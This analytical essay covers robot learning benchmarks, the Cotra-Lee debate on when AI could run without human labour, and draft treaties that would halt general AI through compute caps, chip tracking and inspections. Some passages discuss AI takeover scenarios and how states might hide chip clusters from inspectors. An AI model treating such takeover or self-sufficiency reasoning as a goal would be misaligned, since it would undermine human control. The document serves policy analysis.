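Most general-purpose robot programs are now vision-language-action models, which work much like chatbots. The model converts pictures from the robot's cameras and an instruction in ordinary words into lists of numbers. A neural network, usually trained first on images and text from the web, then produces a short series of target positions for the joints and gripper over the next second or so, instead of a reply. The robot moves to these positions, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats. Roboticists call the learned rule that turns pictures into movements a policy.

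For a long job, a robot needs an intermediate step between the command and its movements. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model from Physical Intelligence that takes a command such as "place the dishes in the sink" and works out a smaller one, such as "pick up the cup", before choosing any movements. Its successor, π0.7, also relies on a second model, which generates an image of how the scene should look after the next step. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, this design lets the company train on failed and slow attempts as well as good ones, because it can label them as such.

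Making use of failures matters because robot data is scarce. Language models could learn from trillions of words that people had already put on the web for other reasons, but nobody had a reason to record the joint angles of a robot arm. According to Holson, people usually collect robot data by steering a robot through a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times. Three hundred 20-second demonstrations take only 100 minutes, but they cover just one task. They are also crude, because the person steering feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Holson guesses that the robots can place things only to within one to three centimetres, which is precise enough for folding towels but not for threading a nut onto a bolt.

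Epoch AI found that the largest models for robot manipulation train on roughly 1% of the computing power that leading models in other fields use. If developers could improve robots just by buying more chips, they would presumably have done so. The funder Coefficient Giving, which cites this research, concludes that the limit appears to be data.

That limit could loosen quickly. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each worked 2,000 hours a year would record 20 million hours of experience a year. But customers would have to employ the robots first, and few want 10,000 machines that are still learning. Starting with specialised jobs is one way around this problem. One of Physical Intelligence's partners uses the company's models to pack orders and says, in an account Physical Intelligence published, that each new version has worked noticeably better. The partner still keeps a team to intervene remotely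 when a robot gets stuck.

### What robots have managed in tests

Tests of the newest models give very different results depending on how familiar the surroundings are. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data by having robots clean the kitchens and bedrooms, with ten trials of each task. The company reported average progress through each task, which can be much higher than the share of tasks finished. In the simulated tests of *X2Real* (2026), for instance, a model called DreamZero scored 34 out of 100 for progress but completed fewer than 5% of its tasks.

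Some results are impressive. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) reported that the model had learned to recombine skills and could use kitchen appliances that were new to it. The Decoder adds that a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate, though the company had collected no folding data for that robot. The company says this matched experienced human operators steering the same robot through the task for the first time. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model called VLAct averaged 92.5% on short, familiar tasks with a physical arm. On longer tasks in unfamiliar conditions, it scored 82.5%, against 47.5% for a comparison model, but the scoring gave partial credit. A robot that completed two of the three steps in clearing a table earned about two-thirds of a point.

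VLAct had only ten attempts at each task, and *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that fewer than fifteen is usual in the field. If a robot succeeds in nine of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

Several groups have measured how much performance falls when conditions change. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) used four tasks, including unzipping a bag and folding shorts, then changed the objects and moved them around. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) tested a physical robot hand with new objects against new backgrounds. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports results from five trials per task on cheap physical robots.

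| Test | Model | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* | π0 | 72.3% | 58.5% |
| *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* | ACT | 48.3% | 5.5% |
| *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* | a comparison model | 46.0% | 0% |
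| *X2Real* (simulated) | wall-oss-preview | 53.9% | 34.3% |
| *VLA-REPLICA* | ACT | 18% | 8% |

All five fell, and the 0% comes from 64 consecutive failures. But π0, which has far broader training than ACT, lost much less of its ability under the same changes, as we'd expect if more varied data helps.

The most discouraging result comes from *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (October 2026), which reports on five general-purpose models without extra training. None succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Success fell below 20% when something hid or covered the object the robot had to pick up, and to zero when the object was inside a container. The researchers suspect that containers were too far from anything in the training data to be a fair test. Models with quite different designs failed in the same ways. I think this suggests a shared cause, probably similar training data, so a better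 design alone may not fix it. The five included π0.5, from 2025, but not π0.7, so the results may understate what the best robots can do now.

Paid work also requires much higher reliability than any of these tests showed. Suppose one person supervises fifty robots, each performing 1,000 actions a day. If 99% of the actions succeed, the supervisor has to deal with 500 failures a day, or about one a minute over an eight-hour shift. At the 96% that PYMNTS reported for robots sorting parts at Mercedes-Benz, there would be 2,000. At 99.99%, there would be only five. The difference between 99% and 99.99% would be hard to see in a video, but it determines whether the robots save any labour.

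### A record in Beijing

A humanoid robot won the Beijing E-Town half-marathon on 19 April 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). The fastest human time is 57:20. A year earlier, the winning robot took 2:40:42 and only six of the 20 teams finished, according to the Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government site. More than 100 teams entered in 2026. Extrapolating from those two races would suggest that robots will very soon outdo people at most physical tasks.

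The conditions of the race suggest otherwise. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) explains that the teams had mapped and rehearsed the course, and that support crews followed the robots. DW notes that barriers separated the robots from the human runners. Only 38% of the entries ran autonomously, and people steered the rest by remote control. The winner still hit a barricade, fell over and needed its handlers to stand it up.

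Brooks told the magazine that people confuse performance with competence. If a person runs a fast half-marathon, we can infer that they could also cross a busy street or carry shopping up the stairs, because human abilities tend to come together. A robot can have one of these abilities without the others. The winning robot had huge hip and knee motors, light shins and small arms, which made it good at running but would make it bad at housework.

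It couldn't have run safely in a crowd either. If a robot doubles in height and keeps its proportions, its mass is eight times as great, since mass varies with volume. At the same speed, its legs carry eight times the energy. When it topples, it also falls from twice the height, so the energy of the fall is sixteen times as great. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. Small humanoids that seem harmless in videos are therefore poor evidence that large ones will be safe in a kitchen.

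The race does show that some hardware problems are getting easier. Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, credits the improvement to ordinary engineering and investment. Yanran Ding of the University of Michigan says that overheating used to limit long runs, and that the winner's maker, the phone company Honor, solved it with liquid cooling. He thinks hardware is no longer the main limit. He seems to be right about legs, but Brooks has the better case about hands.

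### AI without human labour

How soon robots improve also affects how long AI will depend on people. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. It consists of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, and the systems must be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, repair power lines and replace worn-out robots. The necessary equipment must already be in place, so AI that knew how to run a power station but had no robots there would not qualify.

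Cotra chose this milestone partly because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon lose their power supply. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars for years, disagreed with Cotra in their debate in the magazine Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* He puts the chance that AI will no longer need humans within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

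Lee's main evidence is how slowly working robots spread. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown, but its robots are still not everywhere. He can't say exactly why, though he suspects thin profits and the human labour needed for repairs. Waymo's self-driving cars have followed a similar course. Ten years ago they handled about 99% of situations, and it proved very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99%. Lee expects it to take another ten to twenty years to go from a working prototype of a robot with human abilities to hundreds of millions of affordable ones.

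Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, and that these are not very useful mainly because their software is poor. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate. He points to their hands and their durability, since a prototype may need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for thirty years.

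Letting a person steer the same robot is one way to find out who is right. If the person succeeds where the software fails, the body can't be the problem. *RoboDojo* (2026) sets up this comparison on 18 physical tasks, using operators with more than 1,500 hours of practice each. The T-shirt result for π0.7 only partly fits Cotra's view. Matching skilled operators shows that the software is good, but if neither the software nor the operators can do better than about 80%, some of the remaining failures may come from the body or the controls.

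Durability matters less than Lee suggests if production grows fast enough. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids in the first year and double their output every year. After ten years they will have made about ten million. If each robot lasted only a week, there wouldn't be ten million in service at once until the seventeenth year, a delay of seven years. I think Lee's stronger point is his doubt that production would keep doubling, because nobody would keep buying robots that break every week. Factories would buy simpler machines that do 90% of the job and pay a person to do the rest, as they do today.

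### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

If everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and the textbooks, Lee thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing, and much of this isn't in any book. Economists and philosophers call such unwritten knowledge tacit knowledge, and a general AI that had read everything would still lack it.

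Cotra has two answers. The first is that chip plants are profitable enough that companies will train AI on exactly these skills. The second is that future systems may learn well enough to start badly and improve by trial and error, as a new employee does. The first answer is convincing for chip plants, where demand is enormous, but less so for the thousands of suppliers upstream. As the interviewer, Clara Collier, points out, nobody stands to earn much from automating each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those suppliers, so the argument again depends on how soon such robots will exist.

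The jobs that remain for people would also be scattered. Lee mentions climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors to connect cables. If a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be at that mine for the other 1%. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, and she suggests that a few thousand might be enough to help millions of robots keep it running. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, perhaps in the millions, though he admits he doesn't know.

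Both say what would change their minds. Cotra wants to track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids that factories make, and how well general-purpose robots cope with small changes around them. If robots stopped getting better at coping with such changes over the next two or three years, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer. She would also like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and count each year how many people it needs. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoids. A rapid rise in their number, even if they were mediocre, would suggest to him that he was wrong. If specialised robots spread while humanoids stayed rare, he would see that as a sign that people remain essential, whereas Cotra would count any kind of automation as progress.

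I think her count of people is the most useful of these measures because it is the closest to what they disagree about. A company could sell a million humanoid robots as receptionists without making AI any less dependent on miners.

### Would general AI solve robotics?

The main reply to this is that robotics is a research problem, and general AI could do research. If AI running in a data centre could do the work of a million robotics engineers without rest, it might soon solve the problems that have occupied people for sixty years.

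How much this would help depends on how much of the work is physical. Let R be the years of research that software can do, k the factor by which AI speeds it up, and P the years of physical work that it can't speed up. The total time is then

T = R/k + P.

If R and P are both ten years, the job takes twenty years without AI. With research ten times as fast, it takes eleven years, and with research a hundred times as fast, just over ten. These numbers are only illustrative, but beyond a certain point smarter AI saves very little time unless it also reduces P.

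Design, simulation and control belong mostly to R. An AI could draft thousands of designs for a finger and test them on a computer before anyone built one. Simulation has already worked well for legs. Fern's group used simulated physics to train a two-legged robot called Cassie to run, and he thinks the Beijing winner probably learned in a similar way. Hands are harder to simulate because they depend heavily on friction and on how soft things bend. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation* says that simulators still differ from reality in both appearance and physics, so tests on real robots remain the standard. General models may also help with control. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2 already does.

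Physical trials belong mostly to P. To learn how an elbow motor wears over 10,000 hours of use, somebody has to run it that long, which takes about fourteen months without a break. Running a hundred motors side by side for 100 hours gives the same total but shows only what goes wrong in the first 100 hours. Engineers can speed up wear with heavier loads or more heat, but they then have to check that the parts fail the same way as in normal use.

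Clever planning can reduce the number of trials. The method in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation* chooses the tests likely to be most informative, which typically saves 20 to 40 trials out of 100. A far more capable AI might save many more, but it would still have to run some, and each would take as long as the physical process does.

Factories are also slow to build. In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks uses the self-driving car as his main example of how long hardware takes to spread. He first heard a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's in 2012. Waymo is now licensed for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the cars there. Brooks thinks a technology needs more than fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the world economy.

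When a reader suggested that AI was shortening these periods, Brooks called it the mistake of thinking that this time is different. He may be right, but his examples can't settle the question, because sailing ships and shipping containers did not design their own successors. Cotra doubts that physical bottlenecks, regulation and habit together would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities, because that industry is lightly regulated and eager to automate. Such a short delay is more believable for data centres than for quartz mines.

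P could shrink a lot once robots can build robots. Coefficient Giving describes an argument by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar that automated factories could then build more factories, so a labour shortage would no longer limit industrial growth. They call this an industrial explosion. But it can't speed up the first generation of capable robots, which people will have to build in factories that people run.

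General AI might also work around the problem. It could direct human workers who wear cameras and earpieces, which Lee thinks would be possible at least a decade before robots could replace them. He grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with, say, bigger knobs. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might skip metal robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Nobody can build those now, and Lee suspects learning how would take decades.

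### Never, or only later

Physical difficulty will probably delay capable robots, but it is a poor reason to think they will never exist. Ruling them out would require an obstacle that no amount of research could overcome, and neither Brooks nor Lee identifies one. Human hands are physical objects, so physics does not forbid hands that good. Lee comes closest to identifying such an obstacle when he points out that manufactured parts, unlike living tissue, don't repair themselves. He compares robots to aircraft, which outperform birds in many ways, though nobody knows how to build one that can land on a branch and match a bird's efficiency. But aircraft became useful without doing that, and robots may likewise be useful without fingers that heal.

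Brooks doesn't predict "never" either. He expects that within fifteen years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoid, but they will have wheels for feet and often simple grippers for hands. If he is right, some companies' business plans will fail, but machines could still do much of today's physical work by the middle of the century.

The claim that robots will never do everything is easier to defend on economic grounds. People might always be cheaper than robots for the last 1% of many jobs, in which case nobody would bother to build robots that do everything. This could hold for a long time, but robots can keep getting cheaper, as in the example of the cleaner. A government that wanted self-sufficient factories for military reasons might also automate the last 1% at a loss.

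The length of the delay is much less certain than its existence. In Borretti's terms, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 counts strongly against the claim that capable robots are 5-inevitable, because robots fail too often in unfamiliar conditions and going from a working prototype to millions of machines has usually taken too long. The evidence counts only weakly against the claim that they are 50-inevitable, since Lee's median estimate for self-sufficiency, a far more demanding milestone, is fifty years. It gives almost no reason to expect a delay in general AI itself, which needs data centres and chips but can rely on people to build them.

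## The case that general AI can be stopped by agreement

In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed in the magazine Wired that people give up some technologies before anyone builds them, which he called relinquishment. He wanted to limit research into the most dangerous kinds of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines, because each might produce things that copy themselves uncontrollably. He thought governments could check compliance by building on their experience with weapons treaties, and that scientists would have to refuse dangerous work and report colleagues who did it.

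Joy also gave a reason to doubt that this would work. He expected that small groups could misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, without the large plants and rare materials that nuclear weapons need. People who now want to stop general AI start from the opposite premise, that the most capable systems need huge numbers of specialised chips. Very few factories can make these chips, and governments can count them far more easily than they can control the spread of knowledge.

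The journalist Garrison Lovely made the political side of the case in a 2025 Guardian article, "Human-level AI is not inevitable". Altman had told the New York Times in 2019 that technology happens because it is possible, deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer. Lovely replied that technology comes from human choices, and that people can redirect the powerful forces influencing those choices, as they have before. This is a good answer to technological determinism, but it doesn't explain how a worldwide halt would work.

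### A small number of builders

Borretti thinks a halt is practical because, by his count, only two companies are really at the frontier of AI. Both are in the same city, and they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance the frontier slightly. So few people have the necessary skills that they keep moving between the same employers, and the companies adopt each new method at about the same time. Only the United States and China are in the race for advanced AI, he argues, whereas Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons and even North Korea managed to build them.

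The United States and China could start a halt by themselves, but they would soon need almost every other country to join. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop superintelligence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

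A common objection is that general AI is worth too much money for anyone to choose not to build it. Borretti replies that people wouldn't receive the money if superintelligent machines took control, and that rich countries already give up valuable things, such as nuclear power, out of caution. His first reply will persuade only readers who share his fear of losing control. Barnett and colleagues object to the second, arguing that people could give up nuclear power only because it had close substitutes.

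He also says that AI companies have little political power to resist regulation, which seems too optimistic. The physicist Anthony Aguirre also wants a halt, but in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, he complains that companies claim to support reasonable regulation and then oppose almost any particular bill. His example is California's SB 1047, a fairly mild safety bill that most AI companies opposed, publicly or privately.

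### What to forbid

Ideally a treaty would forbid AI systems above a certain level of ability, but nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained. Aguirre proposes limiting computation instead, as do Scher and colleagues. Inspectors can measure computation, and it is a rough proxy for ability because more of it usually produces a more capable system. Both proposals count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.

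| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report training above | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Nobody may train above | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Limit on how fast a finished system may run | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | none |

When Aguirre proposed his cap, it was higher than the computation used to train any existing system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and their computation has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, training runs would grow from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 months, so even this loose cap would soon limit developers.

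Aguirre concedes, however, that a cap on computation is unlikely to prevent general AI unless the cap is quite low. He proposes caps to prevent superintelligence, and relies mainly on liability to prevent general AI, at least until regulators catch up. Developers of systems that are all three of highly capable, general and autonomous would be responsible for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Systems that lack one of these properties, such as self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, would be treated more leniently. He hopes companies would then choose not to build full general AI until they could make it safe.

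Liability might well deter a listed company in California, but it would do much less against a government laboratory or a company in a country whose courts don't want to punish it. The draft treaty is the more serious attempt to stop general AI everywhere. Although Scher and colleagues mainly fear superintelligence, they want to halt progress before anyone builds a general AI that could automate AI research.

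### From the chip factory to the inspector

The draft sets up a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to run inspections. Monitoring starts at the chip factories because there are so few of them. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet light machines used to print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the production line to the data centre that installs it, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making such chips. Members could trade chips fairly freely, but the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chip-making machines. Countries outside the coalition would normally get neither the chips nor the machines. China's chip industry is growing,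 so inspectors would probably have to cover more factories over time.

Existing chips are harder to deal with because they are already scattered around the world. Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and bring it to a site it had declared to the coalition. It would also hand over a register of the chips in these clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they were. Owners would keep their property, though those with small clusters might have to move them and use them remotely.

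Anyone who wanted to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP would first have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal unless the coalition made an exception, for example for medical technology.

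Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing day to day. With 2025 methods, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so slow network cables can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

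Aguirre would build much of this into the chips. A chip can sign messages with a secret key, and a monitoring station can time its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within a millisecond can be no more than 150 kilometres away, since the signal has to make a round trip. The same keys could allow a chip to connect only to others on an approved list, or make it stop after a set amount of computation until a regulator renewed its licence.

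He thinks today's chips already have the features for a first version. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that can withstand a capable state, and they want inspectors on site until then. Their caution makes sense, because a government that controls the building has plenty of time to tamper with the hardware.

The last step is to punish violations. Researchers who broke the rules would face penalties under their own country's law. A government that broke them might face closer monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre, and the others would agree not to treat this as aggression. That threat might deter a small country, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, because attacking a nuclear power could start a catastrophic war. The agreement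 would last between those two only as long as each preferred it to a race.

### What sixteen chips could do

Suppose a start-up owns exactly 16 H100s, the most it could keep without declaring them. They would have cost it about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers and achieve half their maximum speed. Together they then perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a training run of C operations takes

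t = C / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) seconds.

For 10²² FLOP that is 7.3 days, and for 10²⁴ FLOP it is two years. The same calculation for larger clusters gives these times:

| Cluster | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.9 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

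The start-up could train a small model for a week without telling anyone, but it would need approval to train for a month. It could secretly reach the prohibited level only by running its chips at full capacity for two years, and by then its model would probably be out of date.

A company with 1,000 H100s could reach the prohibited level in 12 days, so the draft treaty puts inspectors at such sites. Nobody could train another model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese system that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. But people could still use DeepSeek-V3 itself and train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the limit. The draft doesn't try to withdraw them, because anyone can download many of them. It would freeze general AI at roughly its present level, and the start-up could still build products on models that existed when the treaty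 took effect.

### Why the threshold has to fall

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years a training run of C operations achieves what C × gᵗ operations achieve today. A fixed threshold on training computation therefore permits more capable models every year.

Nobody knows g precisely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found between two and six, and *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from 3 to 60. For the first stage of training language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates 2.1, while an earlier study estimated 2.83 for the same years. As a check, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress by fitting a line to how much less computation later models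 needed to reach similar ability. This method requires only three models of similar ability, so a few unusual releases could change the result considerably.

The uncertainty makes a large difference to how long the draft's threshold would be useful:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP matches 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 years |
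| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 years |

The coalition could keep lowering the threshold, and the draft lets its technical body do so at once in an emergency. But the coalition would eventually have to watch smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. If efficiency triples every year, in about five years a year-long run on those chips would match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today. The chips would also get cheaper. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of the same performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $14,000 after a decade. He accepts that caps on computation may become largely irrelevant in time.

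Scher and colleagues respond by restricting research as well. Their draft treaty would ban research on training general AI with less computation, designing better AI chips, and spreading training across many small sites. They dislike restricting research but think the treaty would fail without it, because ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Sudden advances are also a danger. They cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would.

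A ban on research is much harder to enforce than a ban on large data centres. A new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware, which is what worried Joy. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people and keep track of where they work. That would slow the research but would probably not stop every talented person with an idea and an ordinary computer.

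Limiting computation may itself slow the research, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to inventions that help more as training runs get bigger. If only the other 12% continued under a cap, efficiency would improve by about 9% a year instead of doubling, and a hundredfold gain would take roughly fifty years. This is the most hopeful reading, since the estimate covers only one stage of training and researchers could still discover new methods that work well at 10²⁴ FLOP. Still, past rates of progress come from years of rapidly growing computation, so they may overstate how quickly a threshold would become ineffective.

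### Secret projects

A government could sign the treaty and hide some of its chips. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s would be very hard to hide because of its size and power consumption, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite hard to find.

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under two weeks, so the draft treaty can't guarantee that nobody will cross it. But the same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that developers have already passed without producing superintelligence. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could reach it in about four months, but detection becomes likely at that size. The treaty would probably catch the projects that matter most at first, but its margin of safety would shrink as algorithms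 improved.

The coalition would also rely on whistleblowers. The draft offers them and their families asylum, and a researcher who fears superintelligence has an unusually strong reason to report a secret attempt to build it. Members could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to allow it within 24 hours.

This last provision has a serious weakness. Every such inspection needs the agreement of the whole executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its spies and satellites. But the two countries most able to build superintelligence would have to rely on these more than on inspectors to check on each other.

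AI that is already good at research would also make an agreement harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to check what people do with finished models as well as whether they train new ones. Scher acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft, that harmless AI activity is difficult to tell from dangerous activity. The draft mostly avoids the problem by assuming that existing models can't contribute much to building superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues judged to be roughly true in August 2025. That assumption is less true now, because software agents do a good deal of AI research under human direction. A treaty signed today would need more intrusive checks than the draft describes, or a ban on running some existing models.

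### Military computers

The draft treaty does not exempt military data centres. An exemption would let any government continue its AI programme under military command. Armed forces are unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors, but the draft allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners, as long as the coalition can still establish that nobody is using them for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues admit that these different rules could damage the treaty if countries came to see them as unfair.

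Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by specialists in AI and security, argues that traditional arms control doesn't suit general AI. It proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. That distinction would help a treaty about weapons but do little for a halt on general AI, because a model that can do almost any intellectual task has military uses whoever trained it. The draft applies the same limit to everyone and varies only the method of checking, so it is better suited to a halt, though defence ministries might not accept it.

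Aguirre points out that no army has created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although this is probably possible. He adds that armies chose not to, and that major powers have rarely been stopped from developing a technology they strongly wanted. So the treaty depends on each major power concluding for itself that it doesn't want superintelligence, even under its own control.

### Whether a leaky ban helps the careless

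If careful developers obey a ban and reckless ones cheat, the ban could give the lead to the people who should not have it. This worry supports the opposite strategy, in which a group of democracies tries to stay ahead. *The Hopium Wars* attributes this "entente" strategy to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

The worry is well founded when one company or country stops alone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an American pause would gain only about six months. A worldwide agreement would slow down any cheats too, because they would have to work with a small number of hidden chips and without open recruitment or published research to copy. The 1,000-chip project would be years behind the frontier as it stood when everyone else stopped. It could still overtake the rest if the halt lasted long enough, so the coalition would eventually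 have to find such projects, but it would have some years to do so.

In an earlier chapter, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre argues that a race can end in only four ways: the racers stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to; one wins and prevents the others from continuing; they destroy one another's ability to race; or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. Staying ahead and building general AI first would not be enough to win, because the others would build it soon afterwards. The leader would have to disable its rivals' programmes, and rivals with nuclear weapons might attack before that happened. *The Hopium Wars* concludes that if the United States and China race to general AI, only the machines will win.

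This argument depends heavily on the belief that nobody will know how to control very advanced AI. People who expect developers to solve that problem in time will worry less about a government they trust building it first. Even so, the argument shows that staying ahead is not a safe fallback, because it would probably also end in an agreement or a confrontation.

Rivals could agree to a halt without liking each other. Borretti argues that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and neither government wants to destroy its own country. He is right that a shared danger gives both governments a reason to cooperate, but they also have to agree that the danger is real, and at the moment they may not.

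### The benefits given up

A halt would also harm people. If general AI would have found cures for common diseases, some people it could have saved would die during the halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the forgone capabilities, along with losses to industry and investors and the end of America's lead in AI.

The treaty proposals try to limit the benefits lost by permitting AI for specific purposes, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and self-driving cars, and robots built for particular tasks. Aguirre's liability rules also push developers towards specialised systems. These systems may provide much of what people want from AI, but some benefits probably depend on generality. A system that could take over a whole programme of medical research would need to read, plan, write software and learn from failure, which would make it very similar to the systems the treaty would ban.

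Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the probability of disaster. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies it. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. For someone who accepts a 10% risk, a twenty-year halt gives up little by comparison, because it would delay most of the benefits rather than prevent them. If the risk were one in a million, the same halt would be very hard to defend. The treaty's supporters therefore have to persuade people that the risk is high enough before its technical merits can matter much.

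A halt could also concentrate power, since governments would control the chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That comparison holds only if superintelligence would arrive without a halt. If it would take a century anyway, the surveillance would achieve little.

### How long a halt could last

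A halt on general AI is technically possible, at least for some years, because the chips come from a handful of companies, large training runs are hard to hide, and secret projects would start with far less computing power. This counts against the claim that nobody could stop general AI even by acting together, but it doesn't show that a halt could be permanent. The draft's limits might hold for anywhere from about a year to several decades, depending on how fast algorithms improve without large computers, and the coalition would have to keep tightening them.

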